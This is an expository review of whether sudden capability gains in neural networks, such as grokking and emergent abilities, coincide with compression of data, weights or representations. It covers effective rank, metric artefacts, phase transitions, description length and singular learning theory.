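# Are sudden capability gains in neural networks moments of representational compression?

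## What counts as a sudden gain, and what can be compressed in a network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and the vector of these activations is the layer's representation of that input. Activations vary from input to input even though the weights stay the same.

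Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that grows with the errors in the network's outputs. A run may take anything from a few thousand steps to a million or more. To learn what happened inside the network, researchers save copies of it (checkpoints) at intervals and examine them later. The spacing of the checkpoints limits what they can see. For *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) saved checkpoints of small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and less often after that. Two early events less than 100 steps apart may therefore look simultaneous.

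A network can reach a low training loss by memorising, which in effect means storing each question with its answer, or by generalising, which means finding a rule that also holds for new examples. Researchers can't distinguish the two from the training loss alone, so they keep some examples out of training as test data and measure accuracy on both sets. High training accuracy with low test accuracy indicates memorising.

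Many of the experiments also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only while the gradient of the loss counteracts the shrinking. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple reason to connect this with compression. A positive weight with a maximum size λ and a precision δ can hold log₂(λ/δ) bits, so halving the permitted range saves one bit per weight. This argument is only about capacity. A small weight can still carry detail in its later decimal places, and DeMoss and colleagues found that this happens in practice.

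The standard example of a sudden gain is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on the whole numbers from 0 to 96 that wraps round at 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations. They trained it on half of all the possible equations. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved for about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only at around a million. They left weight decay out of this run to show how late generalisation can begin. In other runs, weight decay more than halved the training data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried.

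### Where a gain begins

A sudden gain is a rise in task performance that happens within a small part of training, after a much longer stretch of little or no progress. Grokking is one kind, in which the network fits its training data early but generalises only much later, and abruptly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) describes a different kind, in a one-layer transformer trained to read 16 numbers and write out the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Every step used 256 freshly generated sequences, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise, and its training and test losses were practically the same. The loss still plateaued and then dropped sharply. This gain cannot be explained as a rule replacing memorised answers. During the plateau, the network had already learned to copy the first number, the only output that needs no addition.

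The definition doesn't settle how sharp a gain must be or when it begins, and researchers differ on both. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) measures how many epochs, or passes through the training data, a run takes to come within 5% of its best training accuracy, and how many more it takes to come within 5% of its best test accuracy. The run counts as grokking if the second period is longer than the first. By this rule, a network that fits its training data at epoch 100 learns steadily if it generalises at epoch 190 but groks if it generalises at epoch 210. This boundary is a convention, and Manning-Coe and colleagues moved runs smoothly across it by scaling the initial weights up or down, with the task and training data unchanged. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had earlier induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated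 it on the algorithmic tasks where it was first found. Whether a network groks therefore depends on how it starts and trains as well as on what it has to learn.

Billa dates an ability to the first step at which accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row. This rule does not test for abruptness, since slow, even improvement also passes. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, use a threshold of 95% test accuracy. In the simpler of their two networks, average test accuracy was 37% at step 10,000 and reached 95% at about step 12,600, so the two rules could date the same jump up to about 2,600 steps apart. Anyone who claims that compression came before the jump therefore needs to say which rule they used to date it.

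*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a training-time phase transition as a jump in test ability that follows when hidden internal variables cross a threshold. That may well be right, but it includes an explanation in the definition. It is safer to define the gain by the performance curve alone and to ask separately what happened inside the network. The curve has to be the one for the task, because *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) finds that many jumps at different times add up to a total loss that looks smooth.

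### Data, model and representation

"Compression" in the claim can refer to the data, the model or the representation, and these need not shrink together.

Data compression is a fall in the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the exact link between prediction and encoding through a method called arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each symbol in the sequence, it narrows the interval to a slice proportional to the probability the model gave that symbol. A binary fraction that picks out the final slice identifies the whole sequence. Narrower slices take more digits to pick out, so a symbol with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at a probability of 1/2 and three bits at 1/8. The total over a text is the model's cross-entropy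 on it, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) restates, and language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy.

In the modular division example, a network that gives all 97 answers the same probability needs log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits, to encode the answer to one equation. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 needs about 0.015 bits. The number of bits can rise between memorising and generalising, because a network that is confident in a wrong answer can need more than 6.6 bits to encode the right one. In the run of Power and colleagues, the loss on the unseen equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell. Since the number of bits is the loss, this fall necessarily meant that the unseen equations took fewer bits to encode.

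The claim is trivial in this first sense, where the data is what gets compressed. A drop in the loss on a task is data compression by definition, so the two always coincide when a jump in ability comes with such a drop. That doesn't explain why the loss dropped when it did. The claim is substantive only when it is about compression of the model or the representation.

The loss leaves out the bits needed to describe the network itself. A receiver needs the weights to decode the data, so strictly their bits should count too, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also points out. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary compression program gzip. Including the weights, at two bytes each, raised the figure to 1,408.9%, because sending one gigabyte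 of text then meant sending 14 gigabytes of network too. With more text, the weights would add a smaller percentage. The same problem arises in its simplest form with a lookup table. The table predicts every stored answer perfectly, so the data need no further bits once the receiver has it, but it is as long as the data, so the total is no shorter. Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing the model with the smallest total, counting both the model and the data encoded with it.

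Model compression is a fall in the number of bits needed to describe a network's weights to a given accuracy. Weights compress little if they must be reproduced exactly. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the weights of a transformer with 38 million parameters, the file shrank only to 92.2% of its original size. DeMoss and colleagues explain that weights are full of random detail left over from their initial values and the training procedure, and random detail does not compress. They therefore simplify the weights first, by rounding them and dropping the weaker directions of each weight matrix, and accept the result only if the loss changes by less than a set tolerance. They then compress the simplified weights with a standard program. The file size is an upper limit on the network's complexity at that tolerance, and it is 30 to 40 times tighter than the limit from direct compression.

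Other measures of the model's size do not always agree. Manning-Coe and colleagues measure compressibility by setting a growing fraction of the smallest weights in each layer to zero and recording how much test accuracy remains. They found no relationship between this compressibility and the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity that is lower when more changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. Both are reasonable ways to estimate how much of the network is used, but a result about one does not apply to the other without further evidence.

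Representation compression is a fall in the number of dimensions a network's activations occupy, in their spread, or in the information they carry about the input. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measures it by running many texts through a language model and stacking the last layer's vectors for each text's final token (a word or piece of a word) into a matrix. The representation is compact if most of the variation in that matrix lies along a few directions.

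Model compression and representational compression are only loosely linked. A weight matrix of rank k has outputs that span at most k dimensions, so a compact model can force a compact representation. But a compact representation does not require a compact model, because a full-rank matrix still gives nearly parallel outputs if a single direction dominates its inputs. Data compression can diverge from both. Li and colleagues examined checkpoints of two open families of language models, OLMo and Pythia, and found that the loss fell almost steadily while the dimension of the representations first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. During the middle phase, the models could encode the data in fewer and fewer bits even as their representations spread across more dimensions.

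Some authors use "compression" in ways that match none of these three senses. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) distinguish "parameter-space compression", in which networks with different fixed settings arrive at the same representation, from "state-space compression", in which a representation predicts its own future better than the individual units do. Neither is a count of bits for the weights or of dimensions in the activations. Their experiments used a fixed random network with a small trained layer on top. Parameter-space compression had made half of its total change by about epoch 8, while state-space compression had made half of its rise by about epoch 40. This result is still a reason not to treat a network's compression as one event with one date.

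### Effective rank

The usual measure of how many dimensions are really in use is the effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007). The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every direction in which its data vary, however slightly. In Roy and Vetterli's example, two strongly correlated quantities have a covariance matrix of rank two, but nearly all of the variation lies along one line, so a sensible count would be just above one.

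The calculation starts from the singular values of the matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure its extent along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to one. The entropy of the shares is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

and the effective rank is exp(H). Entropy is highest when the shares are equal and zero when one share is everything. The exponential turns it back into a count.

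| Shares | Entropy H | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 × 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.386 | 4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.693 | 2 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.0295 + 3 × 0.0461 = 0.168 | about 1.18 |

The matrices in the top and bottom rows both have an ordinary rank of 4, but the bottom one is almost a line, which only the effective rank reflects. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank equals k when a matrix has k equal singular values and no others, and that it never exceeds the ordinary rank. They also prove that multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its effective rank. Weight decay that shrank every weight by the same factor would therefore not lower the effective rank. It can fall only if some directions shrink more than others.

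The meaning of a fall in effective rank depends on the matrix. Mehendale and Chopra apply the measure to weight matrices, where it is relevant to model compression. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) apply it to activations, call it RankMe, and use it to judge image networks without labelled data. They found that, for a given training method, a *higher* RankMe tended to go with better performance on later tasks. Because they compared finished networks rather than moments within one training run, this does not contradict the compression claim, but it does mean that a low value is not in itself a sign of quality. They also warn against comparing values across training methods.

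Papers also differ in the formula they use. Garrido and colleagues and Billa compute the shares from singular values, while Li and colleagues compute them from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. For activations centred on zero, those eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, and squaring gives the largest ones a greater share. The two versions can even move in opposite directions. Suppose that a representation has two equal singular values at one checkpoint, and at a later one has a singular value of 10 and ten of size 1. The effective rank rises from 2 to about 6.3 when computed from singular values, which suggests expansion, but falls from 2 to about 1.7 when computed from eigenvalues, which suggests compression. Values from the two kinds of paper are therefore not comparable, and agreement on the direction of a change needs checking too.

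### What the claim has to show

Manning-Coe and colleagues describe the usual explanation of grokking, which is that more than one representation can solve the task and the network generalises because it compresses to a more efficient one. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Grokking*. They trained a 48-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and concluded that grokking originates from "a spontaneous simplification of internal model structures". They report, as part of their evidence, that the network's vectors for the 97 numbers contract from a disordered cloud to a ring, and that a block of middle layers ends up contributing almost nothing. But they examined the layers only at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, so they can't tell whether a change between two of those steps came before or after the jump in accuracy.

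The general claim holds only if compression of the model or the representation comes at the right time, occurs in most sudden gains, and is a cause of them. The later sections test each condition.

Mehendale and Chopra point out that in grokking, compression usually appears after the network has memorised the training data and its test accuracy has risen, so a single run cannot show which of these events compression is tied to. They therefore trained the same small transformer many times. Every run memorised the data within 250 steps, but the step at which test accuracy reached 95% varied from 6,500 to 21,000. Compression should come early in every run if it is tied to memorising, but later in the runs with later gains if it is tied to the rise in test accuracy.

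Testing whether compression occurs in most sudden gains requires cases unlike modular arithmetic, including tasks with nothing to memorise. Gopalani and Hu's network complicates the picture because its representations were most compact during the plateau before the gain, when the vectors at different output positions were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). The test also requires runs in which no gain ever comes. If the weights or activations of those networks compress just as much, compression happens during training whether or not there is a gain. Mehendale and Chopra therefore followed transformers that memorised their data and never generalised.

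Even if compression occurred at the right time in every case, it might not cause the gain. It could be a consequence of the gain, or weight decay could cause both separately. The recipe in *From Approximation to Emergence* for analysing an abrupt learning event therefore ends with an intervention, which changes the internal variable to see whether the jump moves. If compression drives the gain, imposing it early should bring the gain forward, and preventing it should hold the gain back. But an intervention rarely changes only one thing. For example, the easiest way to cap the rank of a weight matrix is to write it as a product of two thinner matrices, which alters training even when the cap excludes nothing. To control for this, Mehendale and Chopra compare each capped network with a full-rank network that has the same product form. A measure that fails the intervention test may still be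 useful as a warning if it moves early enough and stays still in runs where no gain is coming.

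## Are the jumps real, or produced by how performance is measured?

A sudden gain needs an explanation inside the network only if something in the network changed suddenly. The jump might instead come from how researchers score the network's outputs. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that this explains many well-known cases of "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have.

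### All-or-nothing scores

Many tests score an answer by exact match, which gives 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If a network gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Bits to encode the right answer | Chance that all ten are right |
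|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The step from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five expected errors but raises the exact-match score by only 0.11. The step from 0.8 to 0.95 is half as large but raises it by 0.49. Data compression can therefore proceed steadily while the exact-match score stays near zero and then climbs. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, so the formula is only an approximation.

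Small test sets make the effect stronger. A model with a true accuracy of 0.001 will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it will usually appear unable to do the task.

Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold. The model scores 1 if it gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right one, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

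Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 family of language models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy appeared to jump with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on accuracy. The researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, and found that exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Finally, they deliberately produced a jump in small networks that reconstruct images. Reconstruction error fell steadily as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

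These experiments compare models of different sizes, whereas a sudden gain happens within one training run. The arithmetic applies to both, because p can rise with training as well as with size. But the argument assumes that p rises smoothly. If p itself jumps, a smoother score will not remove the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this possibility and say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

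Some of the jumps in the previous section are hard to explain this way. In Power and colleagues' modular division task, the answer is a single symbol, so errors cannot compound across tokens. In Gopalani and Hu's network, the plateau and the drop appear in the loss itself, which has no threshold.

### Jumps that remain under a continuous score

To test whether a jump survives a change of score, researchers need a rule for locating it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, define the break in a curve f as the step t that maximises

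[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This is the rise over the next Δ steps minus the rise over the last Δ steps, so the break is roughly the point of greatest acceleration. Suppose Δ is 5,000 and a score is 0.50 at step 20,000, 0.51 at step 25,000 and 0.65 at step 30,000. The value at step 25,000 is 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13. If no other step has a higher value, the break is at step 25,000. Every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, however gentle, so the formula will find a break even in a curve with no abrupt change.

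Chen and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words removed from sentences. They trained the model from three random starting points. In each run the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, and two breaks accompanied the drop. At the first, some of the model's attention heads (the parts that determine which other words it draws on) began to focus on grammatically related words. At the second, soon afterwards, the model abruptly got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Between the two breaks, the complexity of its representations rose instead of falling.

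Both measures were accuracies, so Chen and colleagues replaced them with continuous ones, the amount of attention on the correct word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence. The breaks remained. A continuous score can still exaggerate changes in one part of a curve and understate them in another, so the steep drop in the loss is better evidence that the jumps are real.

They also considered whether plotting performance against training steps made the gains look sudden. If the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, moved them further per step during that window, ordinary progress would look like a jump. They therefore replotted the curves against the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting point, and the length of the path the weights had travelled. The jumps appeared in all three plots.

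This evidence counters the objection about thresholds for the jump in BERT, but not for the abilities that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, which involved other tasks and comparisons between models of different sizes. It also doesn't show that the jump is an unavoidable part of learning grammar. Chen and colleagues concede that better architecture and optimiser settings might make such jumps disappear.

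*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues found that certain abilities appear once a model's pretraining loss falls below a particular value, even with continuous scores. This makes a scoring artefact less likely for those tasks, but it doesn't show what changes in the network at that loss.

Billa's experiments show more about what accuracy measures than about whether jumps are abrupt. On every task, accuracy took 3 to 15 times as many training steps to cross 50% as the log-probability of the right answer took to cross its midpoint. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. In the smallest network, for example, accuracy on the middle level of modular arithmetic crossed 50% at step 6,500, so the log-probability would have crossed its midpoint somewhere between steps 430 and 2,200. Billa concludes that accuracy is the better measure of when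 a network gains an ability, because a network that is nearly always wrong cannot yet do the task.

That is a good reason to use accuracy, but the result reproduces the pattern that Schaeffer and colleagues described, across training steps instead of model sizes. Log-probability doesn't give a uniquely correct date either. On a log scale, 0.1 is halfway between probabilities of 0.01 and 1, so an early crossing of the halfway point is partly due to the scale.

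The gap between the two dates matters for forecasting. An internal measure that changes before accuracy does may still change after log-probability, which anyone with a set of test questions and answers can compute without examining the network's activations. The internal measure is worth tracking only if it gives earlier or more reliable warning than log-probability.

### Smooth averages and gradual parts

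A network's total loss can fall smoothly even if it learns each ability suddenly. Suppose a network learns 100 abilities one after another, each in a burst that takes 1% of training and removes 1% of the total loss. The total loss would then fall in almost a straight line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar explanation for the smooth loss of language models, in which a model learns separate units of ability at different times because some are more common in the data than others.

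*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* reports a search for such bursts. The method tracks the loss on each token and divides every change among the directions in which the weights moved. It then groups tokens whose losses changed in a similar way along the same direction. In one test, a transformer with 9 million weights learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1, since at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. When the loss was split by direction, 97% of the tokens in one group involved a carry.

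In 35.5% of the groups found this way, the break came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened. With ordinary loss curves, no group had a break that late. The count uses the same break formula as Chen and colleagues, so it shows that the fastest change came late but not how sharp it was. The researchers also chose the directions, and a burst along one of them may not show up in the network's behavior.

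Averaging over training runs can also hide jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the trained models fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

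As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. A researcher who trains one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump when only the odds of success had improved. This supports the view that a single network either has the ability or lacks it, but it is evidence against the idea that the ability appears at a fixed size.

Conversely, an abrupt change in behaviour can come from parts that change gradually. The ten-token answer is a simple case, because it is correct only if every token is. In a chess example from Chen and colleagues, only large language models could find a checkmate in one move, but smaller ones had been getting steadily better at proposing legal moves, which the task requires. Barez and colleagues describe a case inside the network involving induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated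 sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. In controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues, many heads developed this behaviour gradually, and their largely additive contributions together produced a sharp change in performance.

A gradual internal change is therefore compatible with a real jump in behaviour, and the compression claim doesn't require compression to be as abrupt as the gain. But the claim is harder to test if compression is gradual, because a slow change overlaps with many other events in training. Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect real changes in a network's mechanisms.

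### What "phase transition" means

Papers on sudden gains often call them phase transitions, the physics term for a change in the state of a system made of many parts, such as water turning to vapour. Physicists describe a phase transition with a control parameter, which they can vary, and an order parameter, which measures the state. For water these can be temperature and density. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps at a critical value of the control parameter. In a continuous transition, it stays at zero until the control parameter passes the critical value, then grows smoothly.

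The transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system, it takes place over a range of temperatures that narrows as the number of particles grows. A steep curve at one size is not enough to establish a phase transition, so physicists measure systems of several sizes and check that the change sharpens in the expected way, a method called finite-size scaling.

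*Emergence* (2025) notes that finding the right order parameter often takes brilliant insight, even in physics, and that language model researchers are still struggling to agree on measures that show clear discontinuities.

Most work on neural networks uses "phase transition" more loosely than physics does. Chen and colleagues treat "phase transition", "break", "breakthrough" and "emergence" as synonyms for a sudden change in behaviour during a brief window of training. Barez and colleagues apply the term to any qualitative shift in behaviour or representations, whether or not the shift is discontinuous. Exceptions include a theory by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel that treats grokking in two-layer networks as a first-order transition. In general, though, calling a change a phase transition is not evidence that it is one in the physical sense. Training time is also an unusual control parameter,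 because a network at step 10,000 is still changing, whereas a physicist can hold water at one temperature until it settles.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition during training. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's text, for 600 epochs and from five random starting points. At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 characters. They split this output into words and labelled a word correct if it occurred in the training text. They divided the output into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each.

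Hong and Hong's main measure was the variance of these counts divided by the mean. This ratio is close to 1 for rare, independent events and lower for evenly spread ones. Early in training it was near 1 for correct words and well below 1 for incorrect ones, and by the end this had reversed. Several measures changed together around epochs 230 to 250. The average correct word grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. The training and validation losses stayed smooth. Hong and Hong argue that so many continuous measures changing at once rules out a scoring artefact.

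The evidence is weaker than that because all of these measures depend on the same exact-match label, which counts "you" as correct only if all three letters are right. Longer words need more correct letters in a row, so they would appear late even if the network's predictions improved steadily.

Rising accuracy can also explain the reversal in the ratio, without any reorganisation of the network. If each word is correct independently with probability q, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. This doesn't explain why Hong and Hong saw the ratio for correct words briefly move back towards 1 during epochs 230 to 250, so something more may have happened then. However, they trained networks of only one size and left finite-size scaling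 to future work.

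## Why would description length predict sudden changes?

The total that MDL minimises is the length of a two-part code, one part for the model and one for the data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write it as

L(x) = min over H of [L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)]

Here x is the data, H is a candidate model, L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe it, and P(x | H) is the probability H assigns to the data.

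Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Suppose the receiver already has the list of pairs and needs only the answers. Each answer is one of 113 possibilities, so sending one that the receiver can't predict takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the answers, given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer equally likely | close to 0 | about 87,000 | about 87,000 |
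| Lookup table | about 87,000 | 0 | about 87,000 |
| The rule | 72 | 0 | 72 |

The figure for the rule is the length of the Python expression (a+b)%113, which has nine characters of eight bits each. It leaves out whatever the receiver needs to run Python, which would add the same number of bits however many answers there are.

Compared with guessing, the lookup table only moves bits from the data part of the code to the model part. The model part shrinks if a network goes from the table to the rule, but grows if it goes from guessing to the rule. The total falls in both cases.

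The same arithmetic suggests why a change of model might be sudden. A table of n answers takes about 6.8n bits, while the rule's description has a fixed length. If a network needs 20,000 bits of weights to carry out the rule, the table is shorter up to about 2,900 answers, and the rule is shorter beyond that. The shortest model changes at a single point, even though neither length jumps. This is a reason to expect jumps as the amount of data grows, but it doesn't explain how a network training on a fixed dataset would find the shorter model, or how long that would take.

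### Pricing the weights

A network carries out a rule with weights, and their stored size is a poor guide to how many bits are needed to describe them, as we saw with Llama 2's 14 gigabytes. Part of the stored size comes from random starting values, which a receiver could regenerate from a short seed. Finzi and colleagues note that stored size overstates the number of bits by the most for large models trained on little data.

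One-pass coding, also called prequential coding, avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first example using its network's current predictions, and the receiver decodes it using the same predictions. Both then train their networks on that example in the same way and move on to the next. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the same trained network as the sender.

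The total number of bits covers the data and the network together. To estimate the network's share, Finzi and colleagues subtract the bits that the same examples would take under the final network:

model bits ≈ sum over examples of [log₂ 1/P_current(example) − log₂ 1/P_final(example)]

On a plot of loss against the number of examples, this is the area between the curve and the final loss. The area is large if the loss falls substantially over many examples. It is small if the data are so simple that the loss drops at once, or so random that the loss never drops.

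Finzi and colleagues use the area to estimate epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from a dataset. They consider every program that runs within a time limit T and pick the one that gives the shortest two-part code for the data. The epiplexity is the length of that program, and the time-bounded entropy is the number of bits still needed to encode the data.

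The time limit matters because a good pseudorandom number generator may be a very short program, but no fast learner can predict its output. The output therefore has almost no epiplexity and nearly maximal entropy. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a fixed updating rule. The loss quickly reached its minimum with one rule and never fell with another, and both datasets had little epiplexity. With a third rule, the loss kept falling slowly during training, and the epiplexity was high.

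Epiplexity typically rises with the computing budget while the remaining entropy falls. A learner with more time can use a longer model that encodes the data in fewer bits, so better prediction usually comes with an increase in the model part of the description.

The area estimate depends on how slowly a network learned as well as on what it learned, which is a particular problem when gains are sudden. If a network guesses at 6.8 bits per answer for 10,000 examples and then gets everything right, the area is 68,000 bits. If the plateau lasts for 20,000 examples instead, the area is 136,000 bits, even if the final network is the same. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by searching for the training settings that give the shortest total code.

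The method also requires the network to predict each example before training on it. A grokking run goes through the same examples many times, so the area under its training loss curve is not a code length. Even with fresh data, the subtraction is a heuristic and doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit on the model's description length. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, in which a student network trains on examples generated by a teacher network and the code length roughly measures the gap between their predictions. Its estimates are typically several times smaller, but it takes 2 to 10 times as long.

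### Counting the weights that work

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives another way to measure the description length of a network's weights, based on how precise they must be. If a large region of weight settings gives nearly the same low loss, the sender can specify any point in it, so a rough description is enough.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how fast this region shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

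V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which has a much smaller effect than λ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates the idea with simple loss functions like these:

| Loss, for two weights a and b | Settings with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | a disc with area πε | 1 |
| a² (b has no effect) | a strip with width 2√ε | 1/2 |
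| a²b² | a cross along both axes, with area of order √ε · log(1/ε) | 1/2 |

Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip only by a factor of 10. Every direction in which the loss rises like a bowl adds 1/2 to λ, so a model with d weights and a bowl in every direction has λ = d/2. Neural networks usually have a much lower λ because many changes to their weights don't affect their output. For example, if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding value from the previous layer has no effect, so the weights that produce it can change freely.

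Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead use a sampler that wanders around a checkpoint's weights. At each step, it moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss, adds random noise, and pulls them back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, explain the idea behind it. The more ways there are to change the weights without raising the loss, the more easily the sampler finds points with low loss, and the lower the estimate.

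The formula is easy to check for bowls. The noise raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ) for each bowl-shaped direction. The steepness of the bowl doesn't matter, because a steeper bowl also keeps the sampler closer to the bottom. A flat direction adds nothing. With k bowl-shaped directions, the average rise is k/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives k/2, which is the LLC.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) compared the estimator with known values. For a linear network whose two matrices have rank r and outer dimension 100, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve was about 87r − 0.43r², which has the right shape, but both coefficients are 13–14% too small.

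The estimates for polynomials were also too low, probably because some coefficients have almost no effect on the loss. The hundredth power of 0.5 is below 10⁻³⁰, so a sampler would treat that term's coefficient as free. The estimator thus measures how freely the weights can vary at a limited resolution, whereas the definition is about an infinitely small tolerance. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to the narrow range of inputs, which would make different polynomials equivalent, but two different polynomials cannot agree over a whole interval.

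Another gap is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, while researchers estimate it at checkpoints throughout training. Hoogland and colleagues found the estimates stable if the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but stable estimates can still be wrong.

### From volume to bits

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that the LLC determines the length of a two-part code. The sender and receiver first agree on a finite list of models, chosen so that every model the network can represent is within a tolerance ε of one on the list. Each listed model gets a codeword of length

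log (volume of all weight settings / volume of settings that produce the model to within ε)

so a model that many weight settings can produce gets a short codeword.

The best tolerance depends on the number of examples, n. An error of ε in the model adds about nε to the cost of encoding the data. With ε near 1/n this extra cost stays roughly constant, and a finer list would lengthen the codewords for little benefit. Since the volume shrinks like ε^λ, setting ε to 1/n gives a codeword of about λ log n. The full theorem is that the code's redundancy, the excess over a code based on the true distribution of the data, is

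R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded

An ordinary statistical model with 1,000 weights has a λ of 500, so with 10,000 examples the leading term is about 6,600 bits. If a model with the same number of weights had a λ of 50, the term would be about 660 bits. The theorem assumes independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly, so it applies to real language models only by analogy.

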